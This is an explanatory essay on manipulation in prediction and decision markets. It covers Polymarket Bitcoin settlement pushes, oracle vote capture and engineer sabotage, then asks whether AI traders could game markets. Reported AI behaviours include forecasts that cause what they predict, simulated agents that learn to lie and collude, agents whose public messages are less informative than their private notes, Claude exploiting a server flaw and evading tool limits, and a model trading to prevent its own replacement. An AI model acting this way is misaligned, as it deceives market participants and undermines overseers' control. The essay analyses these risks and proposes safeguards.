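The best evidence of outcome manipulation comes from a market on the price of Bitcoin. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin ended a five-minute period at or above its starting price. A new contract opened every five minutes, day and night. The result depended on a single reading at the close from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

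*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines whether people who held these contracts were trading Bitcoin itself to change the result. The study looks at Binance, the largest exchange, where the price stays close to Chainlink's because traders quickly exploit any gap between exchanges.

A manipulator can profit from pushing the Bitcoin price even when her bet is small, because she only has to move the price slightly in the last few seconds and can sell her Bitcoin afterwards. In a typical five-minute round, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Suppose she buys $500,000 of Bitcoin and loses 0.2% of it, or $1,000, to fees and the falling price when she sells. If the purchase raises her chance of winning by 30 percentage points, she needs only 3,334 contracts to make it worthwhile.

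After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each round, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than before. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of rounds that were still close to even odds, where moving the price was most likely to change the outcome. About a quarter of the final price movement in those rounds reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in other rounds. Price movements caused by real news about Bitcoin's value should have lasted longer.

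Dai and colleagues then flagged the 10% of rounds in which the final burst was largest compared with that round's usual trading. This measure didn't use the contract's price or the result. The flagged rounds were more often at night and on weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price. The table shows how often the less likely side won:

| Favourite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog won after a push in its favour | Underdog won in normal rounds |
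|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

Traders could buy a contract on the underdog in the last row for 10 cents or less, and after a push it was worth 34 cents on average.

These figures show that the pushes changed results, but not why people made them. Any large burst of buying raises the price, so rounds with such bursts will have more upsets than quiet rounds even if the buyers don't know about Polymarket. The 10% cut-off is also a convention, so it doesn't mean people manipulated a tenth of all rounds. The evidence of a deliberate strategy is that the extra trading began when the contract did, was concentrated where it could change the result, and had effects that quickly faded.

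### Hedging, luck and intent

Hedging by market makers could push Bitcoin's price up without anyone meaning to change the result, so this explanation has to be ruled out. Market makers earn a living by continually offering to buy and sell. If they had sold a lot of contracts that pay out when Bitcoin goes up, they would lose money on a rise and could protect themselves by buying Bitcoin.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons why hedging can't explain everything. When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the value of the contract, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet a push against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more overturned the result a third of the time. The timing doesn't fit hedging either, because market makers built up their exposure gradually over the five minutes, but the Bitcoin purchases came in a single burst at the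 end. Some of the trading in closer rounds could still have been hedging left until the last moment.

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so it is possible to see which accounts, or wallets, made money. The study labels a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five flagged rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Only 821 wallets met this test, or about one in 300. Before fees, the profits were:

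| Group | Wallets | Flagged rounds | Other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Nobody observed these traders' intentions or matched their wallets to the people buying Bitcoin on Binance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could meet the test through luck or unrelated information. Because the test selects winners, the wallets that met it were bound to show a profit in the flagged rounds, and everyone else a loss. Their lack of profit in other rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who had merely been lucky in the flagged rounds would also break even elsewhere. The $8.2 million estimate therefore includes some profits from luck. The evidence from Bitcoin's price doesn't have this selection problem.

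### What happened when Polymarket averaged the price

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule as the five-minute contract and was popular before the five-minute version existed. Trading in the ten seconds before it settled rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal afterwards. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the longer horizon. In their model, more trading before the close makes it less likely that the price is near enough to the threshold for one push to decide the result.

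This is probably only part of the explanation. If Bitcoin's price moves like a random walk, its typical movement grows with the square root of time. Tripling the horizon would then make a very close finish about 42% less likely, which is not enough to reduce a 50% increase in trading to a 7% increase. The fifteen-minute figures also come from earlier months, when fewer people may have thought of the trick.

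A better test came in August 2026, about a month after Bloomberg reported the first version of the study. Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, using the last 30 seconds from 7 August and the last 60 seconds from 14 August. A push in the final ten seconds now moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The study compares the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule:

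| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trading in the last ten seconds, compared with before Polymarket's contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Underdog's wins after a push against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more | 27% | 2.5% |
| The same underdogs' wins in normal rounds | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of labelled wallets in flagged rounds | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The profits belong to a different group from the original 821, made up of 921 wallets that met the same test before the switch. Only 323 of them were still trading afterwards. Some of the fall would have happened even if the rules hadn't changed, because lucky traders don't usually stay lucky. But luck can't explain why large pushes stopped changing results, or why the extra trading was no longer concentrated in close rounds. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that manipulators had started spreading their purchases over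 the whole minute.

Averaging worked here because a late push had been cheap and brief, but it would do little to stop the software engineer, who has months to delay a release.

### Who declares the result

A trader who can't influence an event may still be able to influence the announcement of its result. No data feed can settle a question such as whether two countries have reached a peace deal, so somebody has to read the market's rules and decide.

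For many such questions, Polymarket relies on a blockchain service called UMA. Someone proposes a result and puts down a deposit. The result stands unless somebody objects, in which case people who hold UMA's tokens vote and the winning answer is final. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, describe a failure of this process in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Traders had exchanged about $7 million. Somebody proposed "Yes" although the countries had not reached a qualifying agreement, somebody else objected, and the process still ended in "Yes". People who held "Yes" contracts received money that should have gone to the other side, though the wrong result doesn't prove that voters had bet on it.

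Other disputes have no obvious right answer. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports an argument over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. A voter with a large bet could easily defend either reading.

Controlling the vote can be very profitable, because contracts on the losing side cost almost nothing once the truth is known. Suppose an attacker buys a million of them at 2 cents each. If she swings the vote, she turns $20,000 into $1 million. To deter this, UMA relies partly on the threat that a corrupt vote would reduce the value of the voters' own tokens. But if she needs $1.5 million of tokens to control the vote and the scandal lowers their value by 20%, she loses only $300,000 on them and still makes $680,000 overall.

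Liu and colleagues propose adding a second stage, in which anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could put down a deposit and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the tokens staked on the wrong answer and use them to compensate those who lost money. The attacker would then lose all $1.5 million. In general, the stake needed to control a vote must be at least as large as the possible gain from corrupting it. If a simple majority wins and the possible gain is $980,000, voters must together stake at least $1.96 million.

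They also have to be paid for checking the evidence, or too few will take part. In a simulation based on past Polymarket disputes, the reward needed was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets that the scheme accepted, and it stayed below $500 when checking was costly. But the scheme accepts only markets that attract enough stake, and it depends on a reviewer whom nobody can bribe. The reviewer could confidently punish the voters in the Ukraine case, but would find it much harder to decide who was wrong about "permanent" peace.

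### Arbiters who have placed bets

In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) assume that some of the people who declare the result have also bet on it, and try to make honest reporting worth more to them than winning the bet.

The first change is to make each contract pay the fraction of arbiters who report that the event happened, instead of $1 or nothing. With a simple majority vote, one arbiter can sometimes change every contract's value by a full dollar, but with ten arbiters and fractional payouts, she can change it by at most 10 cents.

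They then pay each arbiter for agreeing with another one chosen at random. Call the size of these payments k. An arbiter who holds n contracts has no reason to lie, if the others are honest, as long as

k ≥ 2n / (m × δ)

where m is the number of arbiters and δ measures how clear the question is. More precisely, δ is how much an arbiter's own observation changes the chance she gives to another arbiter seeing the same thing.

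Suppose one of ten arbiters holds 500 contracts that pay if the event happened, and she sees that it didn't. A false report would earn her $50 on her bets. If the question is fairly clear, she might expect another honest arbiter to agree with her 90% of the time if she tells the truth and 10% of the time if she lies, so δ is 0.8. The formula gives a k of $125, which in this symmetrical case means $62.50 for each agreement. Lying reduces her expected payment for agreement from $56.25 to $6.25, which cancels the $50 gain.

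For a vague question, where those chances are 60% and 40%, k would have to be $500. Settling an argument over a word like "permanent" this way is therefore expensive. Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the total payment, because each has less influence but also receives a smaller payment.

Freeman and colleagues would raise the money from trading fees. They calculate that for a clear question, a fee below 5% would be enough even if one arbiter supplied 2% of the money traded, provided each person traded only once. They would also assign arbiters after trading ends, so that nobody could buy contracts in a market knowing they would judge it. The main weakness is that honesty is an equilibrium but may not be the most profitable one, because arbiters can also earn the agreement payments by all giving the same false answer.

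### Backing an action and then helping or sabotaging it

In a decision market, a trader can influence both which action the company takes and how well it turns out. Suppose a company will choose between two product designs using the highest-price rule. Design A has an 80% chance of being ready on time and design B has a 70% chance, and the prices are correct. Every 100 contracts that somebody buys or sells move a price by one cent. An engineer who will work on whichever design the company chooses has two ways to profit:

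| | Back B, then work harder | Bet against A, then sabotage it |
|---|---|---|
| Price change before the decision | B rises from 70 to 81 cents | A falls from 80 to 71 cents |
| Design chosen | B | A |
| Contracts bought | 1,100 on success | 900 on failure |
| Average price paid | 75.5 cents | 24.5 cents |
| Chance of winning after she acts | 95% | 70% |
| Expected profit, before the cost of acting | $215 | $410 |
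| Company's chance of being on time | 95% | 30% |

The first strategy is good for the company, which would otherwise have chosen A and had an 80% chance. The second is very bad for it, and the company can't detect the danger from the price. In an ordinary market, the engineer could keep betting against A until its price fell to 30 cents. Here she must stop while A is still ahead, because otherwise the company would choose B and the market would refund her bets. The price of A therefore stays too high until the company chooses. If trading continues after that, she can buy more contracts against A without risking a refund, so the company should at least close the market when it decides.

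Choosing partly at random makes sabotage more tempting. With 900 contracts, lowering A's chance of success by 50 points is worth $450 to the engineer, so she wouldn't do it if sabotage cost her $2,000. But suppose A has only a 10% chance of being chosen and the company multiplies the payments by ten to keep forecasts honest. If the draw then selects A, sabotage is worth $4,500, and she can wait for the draw before deciding. The weighting removes her reason to lie about the designs, but it multiplies N in the profit condition for exactly the actions the company expected to reject.

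Wüthrich and colleagues point out that research on forecasters who can influence events generally leaves out the decision maker. Theorems about honest decision markets usually assume that each action's chance of success is fixed. A scheme could therefore meet the standard in either line of research and still fail when a trader can influence both the decision and the outcome.

The measure of success needs protection too. Under futarchy, bets would settle on an official index of national welfare, so the statisticians who compiled it would have the same power over payouts as UMA's voters. A company that judged designs by their release date could face arguments about whether an unfinished product counted as released.

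Banning people who can affect the result from trading would guard against manipulation but exclude some informed traders, since, as Chakraborty and Das note, a trader's knowledge of an event sometimes comes from her power to influence it. A ban would also conflict with Hanson's remedy for selection bias, which depends on letting insiders trade. A company could compromise by allowing its engineers to bet only on success, but this would remove their reward for warning that a project is going to fail as well as the reward for sabotage.

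## Whether an AI system could profit by gaming a market that rewards it

In theory, an AI system could profit by gaming a market, and simulated agents have learned to do it. None of the studies described here found an AI system deliberately manipulating a real prediction market. How easily one could profit this way depends mostly on whether rivals can correct it and on what it can do outside the market. The simplest case is a single AI forecaster with no rivals.

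### A lone forecaster that influences what it predicts

Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a start-up will raise the money it needs. If it forecasts 10%, investors stay away and the chance is 10%. If it forecasts 60%, enough investors join in to make the chance 60%. Both forecasts are honest, because each is correct once investors have read it. But under the quadratic rule, the 10% forecast earns 0.82 on average and the 60% forecast earns 0.52. The system earns more by forecasting 10% because that forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

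A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study how such predictions affect a forecaster's incentives. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. In their main example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system forecasts a probability p, the actual chance of a run becomes

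p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these are the fixed points. The quadratic rule pays as follows:

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance after people read it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

The fixed points at 10% and 90% earn the system the same reward, although the bank probably survives at the first and probably fails at the second. The system earns the most by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is slightly too high, but it makes a run so likely that it earns more than any correct forecast.

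Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, another forecast can score higher than the only fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

The error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Suppose each percentage point on the forecast moves the actual chance by s points. Under the quadratic rule, a best-paid forecast other than 0% or 100% satisfies

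forecast − actual chance = s × (forecast − 50%)

For example, if 30% is a fixed point and s is 0.2, the forecaster does best by reporting about 23%, which makes the actual chance about 29%. This raises her average score only from 0.580 to 0.585. The error can never be more than half of s, so a forecast with little influence can't be far wrong. But when a decision is based on forecasts, their influence can be very large, because a change of one percentage point may switch the choice from wind to solar.

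For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a sponsor who knows the maximum influence can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes. But the stakes must then vary enormously, perhaps from a few cents for accuracy near 50% to millions of dollars near 67%. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-paid forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where the maximum is about 1.4. These cases used randomly generated influence, so they don't show how large the error would be in practice.

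### Why the training method matters

The theorems describe a forecaster that maximizes its expected score, including by changing the outcome. A trained AI system may not behave like this. Suppose developers repeatedly adjust the bank forecaster to match the chance of a run that followed its previous forecast. If it starts at 50%, its forecasts drift down to 10%, and if it starts at 70%, they drift up to 90%. Either way, it ends at an honest forecast that it didn't pick for its score, but its starting point may have determined whether the bank survives.

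Training that tries many forecasts and reinforces the best-scoring ones could instead teach the system to forecast a run with certainty. Giving it credit for only one forecast at a time would not prevent this, because the forecast changes the outcome it is scored on.

Competition also helps. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has only a small influence on the price, the market settles near a fixed point. The price is then roughly accurate, but the market could still settle near the fixed point with the bank run. Hudson's zero-sum scores, described earlier, remove a forecaster's preference for predictable outcomes by making it compete with others that have the same information.

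### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

A more direct solution is to pay the forecaster only when its answer can't influence anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. In their design, the oracle gives its answer and a random draw then decides what happens to it:

- Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
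- Occasionally, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

They call the second result an erasure and the design a counterfactual oracle. The oracle can earn a reward only after an erasure, so its best answer is what it would expect to happen if nobody read the answer. Suppose the bank would have a 20% chance of a run without a forecast. The oracle reports 20%, even though publishing this number would lower the chance to about 16%. It gains nothing by causing a run, because it receives no reward when people can react.

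Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read a prediction, the company earned its normal profit. If people read it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the normal profits almost perfectly, but its predictions were still wrong when published. For example, when it predicted 6 for a company whose normal profit was 6, the company earned 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true after publication.

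This kind of error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that turn out to be wrong because somebody acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can give such a warning without losing any reward. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning, so users never have to throw away a real answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of causes and effects to show that, in the original design, events after people read the answer don't affect the reward, so the oracle has no reason to try to influence those events.

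The scheme works only if the outcome can be checked automatically and the oracle can't manipulate the check. After an erasure, users must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could then predict what happens when they act on the second's answer, instead of what happens without a forecast. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if 1% of its answers are erased, it gets no feedback on the other 99%.

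### Erasure compared with random choice

Dynomight similarly proposes counting bets only when a coin toss makes the decision. Both schemes pay for forecasts in cases the forecaster couldn't influence, but they remove different kinds of influence.

Suppose a company asks a counterfactual oracle how profitable solar and wind would be. After an erasure, the company has to decide without seeing the answer. If it always chooses wind in that case, it never tests the solar forecast, and the oracle has no incentive to make that forecast accurate. So the company still needs to choose at random after some erasures.

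Random choice alone stops the forecaster from gaining by steering the company towards solar, but if investors can read the forecast, a gloomy one might still make solar fail. Combining random choice with hidden forecasts would solve both problems. In a small share of cases, the company would hide the forecasts and choose at random, and it would pay only for the forecasts made in those cases. It would lose the advice in those cases and sometimes make a bad choice.

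Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest another method for decisions such as which research project to fund. The oracle may only name one project from a list. The funder funds that project and another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. The oracle then does best by naming the project it expects to be most successful. Like paying an expert for success, this gives the funder a recommendation without a full forecast. It also costs twice as much as funding one project, and the oracle could profit by sabotaging the other project if it had a way to.

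### How well AI systems trade

AI traders are already entering real markets. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade on real events. The trading app Robinhood had announced in May that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

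An AI trader could exploit a market's flaws only if it understood the market well enough. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade from January to March 2026. On Kalshi, every model lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where the models could search for promising markets and traded for a shorter time, the average loss was 1.1%. Models that did more research did not get better results.

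One model won 71% of its settled Polymarket bets, but a high win rate doesn't necessarily bring a profit. A trader who pays 75 cents per contract and wins 71% of the time loses about 4 cents per contract on average. The models in this experiment couldn't reliably beat other traders at forecasting, but it is nearly a year old and much stronger models have appeared since. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models could have manipulated prices, because their accounts were small and the rules limited how much they could put into any one market.

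Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI traders could work out what other traders knew from their trades. In each market, three agents received different pieces of information that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question. The agents traded through an automated market maker in four kinds of puzzle. The table shows the final price of the correct answer in a typical market:

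| Puzzle | Median final price of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | Almost $1 |
| Medium | Almost $1 |
| Hard | 73 cents |
| Very hard | 50 cents |

The main experiment used models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Galanis repeated it in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These stronger models did better on the first three puzzles but not on the hardest, where they produced prices near 50 cents instead of the earlier models' confident wrong answers. This is still an improvement for a decision maker, because she can see that a price of 50 cents gives her no guidance.

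Galanis also started some markets at 30 or 70 cents instead of 50, to see whether a manipulated price would mislead the agents. The starting price made no detectable difference on average, but it did on the hardest puzzle. A manipulator might therefore have the most success when AI traders can't work out the right answer.

### Deception without much planning

Some agents in Galanis's experiment could post public messages and also wrote private notes to themselves. In 99% of the markets, the public messages were on average shorter and less informative than the notes. When Galanis told new agents what had happened in earlier markets, those agents became more deceptive, but prices did not become more accurate.

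A successful bluff also takes planning over several trades, and Galanis found little sign of that. In markets that ran for nine rounds, the agents revealed more of their information in rounds 3, 6 and 9. This made sense in the final round, when they had nothing left to protect, but after rounds 3 and 6 they became secretive again. Telling them to consider their profits in all future rounds made no difference.

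This is somewhat reassuring about multi-step bluffs, though the evidence comes mainly from outdated models. But an agent would need only one trade, just before the close, to lie about solar and wind under the highest-price rule.

### Agents trained by a decision market

Wang and Pfeiffer simulated agents that learned from a decision market's payments, and the results show which kinds of manipulation are easy to learn. Each agent privately saw a coloured ball drawn from one of two urns, and a red ball was evidence in that urn's favour.

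Under the highest-price rule, an agent trained alone often learned to be honest, even though lying would have earned it more. In other runs, it learned to forecast one urn correctly and understate the chance for the other. An agent that had drawn a red ball from one urn could earn more if the decision maker chose that urn, so it made the other urn look worse.

The agents learned this lie only after good news. After a blue ball, the agent would have had to lie much more about the other urn to change the choice, and a smaller lie lost it money. The training method improved the agent's behaviour in small steps, so it didn't find a lie that was profitable only when large. A system that can reason through the rules might find such a lie without trial and error.

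With three agents, the first used a different strategy. It exaggerated the chances for both urns, and the others corrected its estimates. The final forecasts were quite accurate, but the first agent took most of the reward.

This works because of selection bias. Suppose each of the two urns has a 50% chance of being good and the first agent knows nothing more. Later agents will find out which urns are good, and the decision maker will choose a good one if there is one, so the chosen urn has a 75% chance of being good. If the first agent raises both forecasts from 50% to 75%, it expects to earn 0.125 under the quadratic rule without contributing any information. With random choice and weighted payments, it would expect to lose 0.25, because both urns would count equally whether they were good or bad.

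A sponsor who looked only at the final prices and decisions would miss this problem. It matters because agents with real information would have less reason to take part if someone else collected most of the reward.

### Traders that learn not to compete

AI traders could also keep prices inaccurate by trading too cautiously. For example, two traders might know that an asset is worth $3 more than the market expects. The more they buy, the higher the price rises and the less they earn on each unit. In a standard model, competition leads them to raise the price by $2 on average. If they agreed to hold back, they would raise it by only $1.50, which would make it less informative to the decision maker. Each would earn 12.5% more than if they competed, provided the market maker kept the same pricing formula.

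In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that learned by trial and error and could not communicate. The traders often earned more than they would have under competition, and prices became less informative. Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen.

In some markets, the traders learned to punish one another by all trading aggressively after a large price change, which cut everyone's profits. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near its usual level. The strategy worked only when there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information.

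In noisier markets, the traders held back because they drew the wrong conclusion from chance losses. A trader that lost money on a large order through bad luck might stop placing large orders and so never find out that it had been unlucky, while one that won by luck would keep placing them until its luck evened out. Bad luck therefore had a more lasting effect than good luck, and the traders gradually abandoned aggressive strategies that would have been profitable.

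Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, designed a test to tell these explanations apart. They copied a simulated market, forced one trader to be more aggressive in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two markets. Simple learning traders had cut back their trading 86% of the way from the competitive level to that of a cartel, in which traders share the profits a monopolist would earn. But nobody was enforcing the cartel. In the main test, the rival did not react at all, so the more aggressive trader made more money.

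Small language models gave a similar result. Copies of one model, trained by trading with each other, learned to order a quantity equal to the number they saw for the asset's value. In one market, this earned them as much as a cartel would have earned, but the model traded the same way when it had no rival. GPT-5.5, which Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, traded at close to the competitive level.

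The best remedy depends on why traders hold back. If they do it out of habit, a newcomer can profit by trading more. In the $3 example, one trader who stopped holding back would earn 12.5% more and raise the combined price change from $1.50 to about $1.88. If the others would punish the newcomer, letting more traders in might not be enough. Tran and Yu did find punishment, though in a different game, where firms set prices for their products.

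### Many copies of one model

Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm. They say this made collusion easier but was not essential. Real traders might also rely on the same few AI models, and the copies could then damage a market without coordinating. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can produce good prices from unskilled traders if their errors are independent, but copies of one model may all make the same errors.

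Suppose the price is the average of 100 traders' estimates, and each estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points, and adding more traders barely reduces the error. A decision maker who saw 100 separate accounts agree could be badly overconfident.

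Copies that shared their profits would be equivalent to a single trader who can trade several times, so the honesty results for myopic traders don't cover them. One copy could bluff at a loss, and another could profit after outsiders followed the bluff.

Sharing would also weaken Hudson's zero-sum scores. If both forecasters were copies that cared only about their combined reward, that reward would always be zero, whatever they said, so the scores would give them no reason to be honest or to lie. This follows from the payment rule, but it is still a guess that copies of a real model would treat one another's rewards as their own.

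### Money and speed

Most human traders in prediction markets bet very little. Pew Research Center (2026) studied 11,989 Polymarket accounts over six weeks and found that the typical user made 46 trades, averaging $6.50 each. Dai and colleagues cite several studies showing that a small group of sophisticated traders makes most of the profits. An AI system that joined this group could make enough money to move prices in small markets, although the losses in the Prediction Arena experiment suggest that early 2026 models were not close to doing so.

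Limiting how much each account can bet in any one market helps less than it might appear to. Zhang and colleagues did not let a model put more than 15% of its account, or $1,500 at the start, into any one market. In the earlier example, a trader wanted the company to choose the worse action, B, and the market's liquidity was $10,000. Raising B's price from 50 to 60 cents would cost $2,231, so the limit would stop her. But she could instead raise B's price to just over 55 cents for about $1,054 and push A's price down to 55 cents for about $870, and both trades would be within the limit. A sponsor would need to limit the total that one person or company could bet across all the actions, including through different accounts.

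Speed matters most just before the market closes, when a fast trader can change the choice and leave nobody time to respond. The models in Prediction Arena made decisions only every 15 to 45 minutes, but an AI agent could write an ordinary program to place its orders in a fraction of a second. Averaging prices over a set period, as MetaDAO does, would reduce the advantage of speed. Fast rivals would also help if the rules let them profit by correcting the price.

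### An AI that can change the result

An AI agent may also be able to affect the event it has bet on, or the record that settles the bet. As with a human trader, interfering is profitable if it raises the agent's expected winnings by more than it costs.

AI agents could make manipulation worthwhile in much smaller markets. Suppose somebody holds 100 contracts that pay $1 each and could raise the chance that they pay out by 30 percentage points by submitting a false report. An employee would be foolish to risk her job for an expected gain of $30. An agent might need only $1 of computing time, and the threat of losing a job would not deter it. Doing this in 1,000 markets would bring an expected profit of about $29,000. The agent's owner might face legal penalties, but these would affect its behaviour only if the owner or developer had made it take them into account.

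AI agents have already reached the kinds of website that might settle a bet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites but should not have. Claude submitted a sensitive form, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

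Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. None involved a bet or any attempt to profit from a market. They show only that an agent may have the access it would need to do so, and that restrictions on its tools may fail.

Keeping trading separate from other work would reduce the danger. Prediction Arena's software limited the models to an exchange, web search and a place to store notes. An operator can restrict an AI trader this way far more easily than a human employee. But Anthropic found that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages, so even a tool meant only for reading needs testing. Separating trading from other work would also fail if one copy of a model placed the bet and another, working elsewhere, changed the result on its behalf.

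The market can also make interference harder. Dai and colleagues found that manipulators largely stopped profiting from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts after the exchange began settling them on an average price. For a contract that depends on an official record, the sponsor could require two independent sources and wait several days before paying, so that someone has time to notice a false entry. A counterfactual oracle needs the same protection, because if it could alter the record used to check its unread answers, it could earn a perfect score without predicting anything.

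### An AI that cares about the decision

An AI system might also favour a particular decision regardless of its trading profit. Suppose a laboratory uses a market to help decide whether to replace a model, and one of the traders is an agent built on that model. If the agent's behaviour favours keeping the model in use, it could accept trading losses to influence the decision.

No experiment described here has tested this situation in a market. Anthropic's alignment research blog describes test cases in which models acted on their own motivations against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human coworker. These cases make the concern reasonable, but they don't show how often a model would spend money to change a market's advice.

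A simple condition describes when it would pay:

V × d > m × L

V is how much the agent values getting the decision it wants, d is how much its trades raise the chance of that decision, and L is the expected trading loss. The last term, m, is the weight the agent gives to losing a dollar. A human trader who bets her own money has an m of about 1 if she measures V in dollars. An AI agent that trades with its owner's money could have an m close to zero.

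Which safeguards work depends on whether a trader cares about money. In the example with prices meeting at 55 cents, the manipulator needs $1,924 to place her bets but expects to lose only about $50 if nobody responds. Raising the expected loss would deter someone who cares about money but not an agent with an m of zero. Only a limit on how much it could bet would hold that agent back.

### Money is not training reward

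A market's payments go to whoever owns the account, so they don't necessarily reward an AI trader as they would a person. Training reward is a separate number that developers use to adjust a system's behaviour, and they may base it on trading profits, customers' approval or something else. After training, the system might receive no reward at all, but it will keep behaving as it learned to.

A company could therefore adopt strictly proper payments and still have a dishonest AI trader. If the trader learned in markets that used the highest-price rule, it might keep understating the alternatives in a market where this loses money. Tran and Yu saw a simple version of this in their price-setting game. A small model learned to charge its costs plus half a unit of currency, which was about right. When they multiplied all the prices by ten, the model still added half a unit, although it should have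 added nearly five.

Training on the right payments should discourage manipulation that loses money, because losses lower the reward. The behavior a model learns also depends on which payments count toward each action's reward. Tran and Yu trained a model against a rival that kept undercutting its prices. When they credited each action with later profits as well as immediate ones, the model learned to match the rival's cuts. In four of nine runs, this made undercutting unprofitable when the model played against a copy of itself. When they credited only immediate profits, the model learned a fixed markup and ignored its rival.

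This suggests that developers could make bluffing less likely by rewarding an AI trader for each trade separately, which would bring it close to the myopic trader that the theorems assume. It wouldn't make the trader fully competitive, since the copies that earned cartel-like profits out of habit did so even when training ignored the future. It also wouldn't deal with an agent that wants a particular decision, if no such decision came up in training.

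### When gaming pays

The conditions and the most relevant safeguards are as follows:

| Situation | Gaming pays if | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone AI forecaster | Its forecast can make an outcome more likely and easier to predict | Pay only for unread forecasts, and choose at random in those cases | It gets little feedback, and the company must accept some bad choices |
| An AI trader under the highest-price rule | A lie can prevent the market from scoring one of its forecasts | Choose partly at random and weight the payments | It can still bluff over several trades |
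| Copies that share profits | One copy can gain more from a bluff than another loses | Limit total bets by owner, and use different models | Owners can hide links between accounts |
| An agent that can affect the result | Its bets gain more than interference costs | Separate trading from other work, and protect the record | Another copy may have the access it lacks |
| An agent that wants a particular decision | It values the decision more than the money it expects to lose | Keep it out of that market, or strictly limit its bets | The company may not know what the agent wants |

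Some of these safeguards make other problems worse. For example, weighted payments remove an AI trader's reason to lie about an unlikely action but make rigging that action's result more profitable, as with the engineer described earlier. The company should therefore cut off the trader's access to the project and its records before it introduces random choice.
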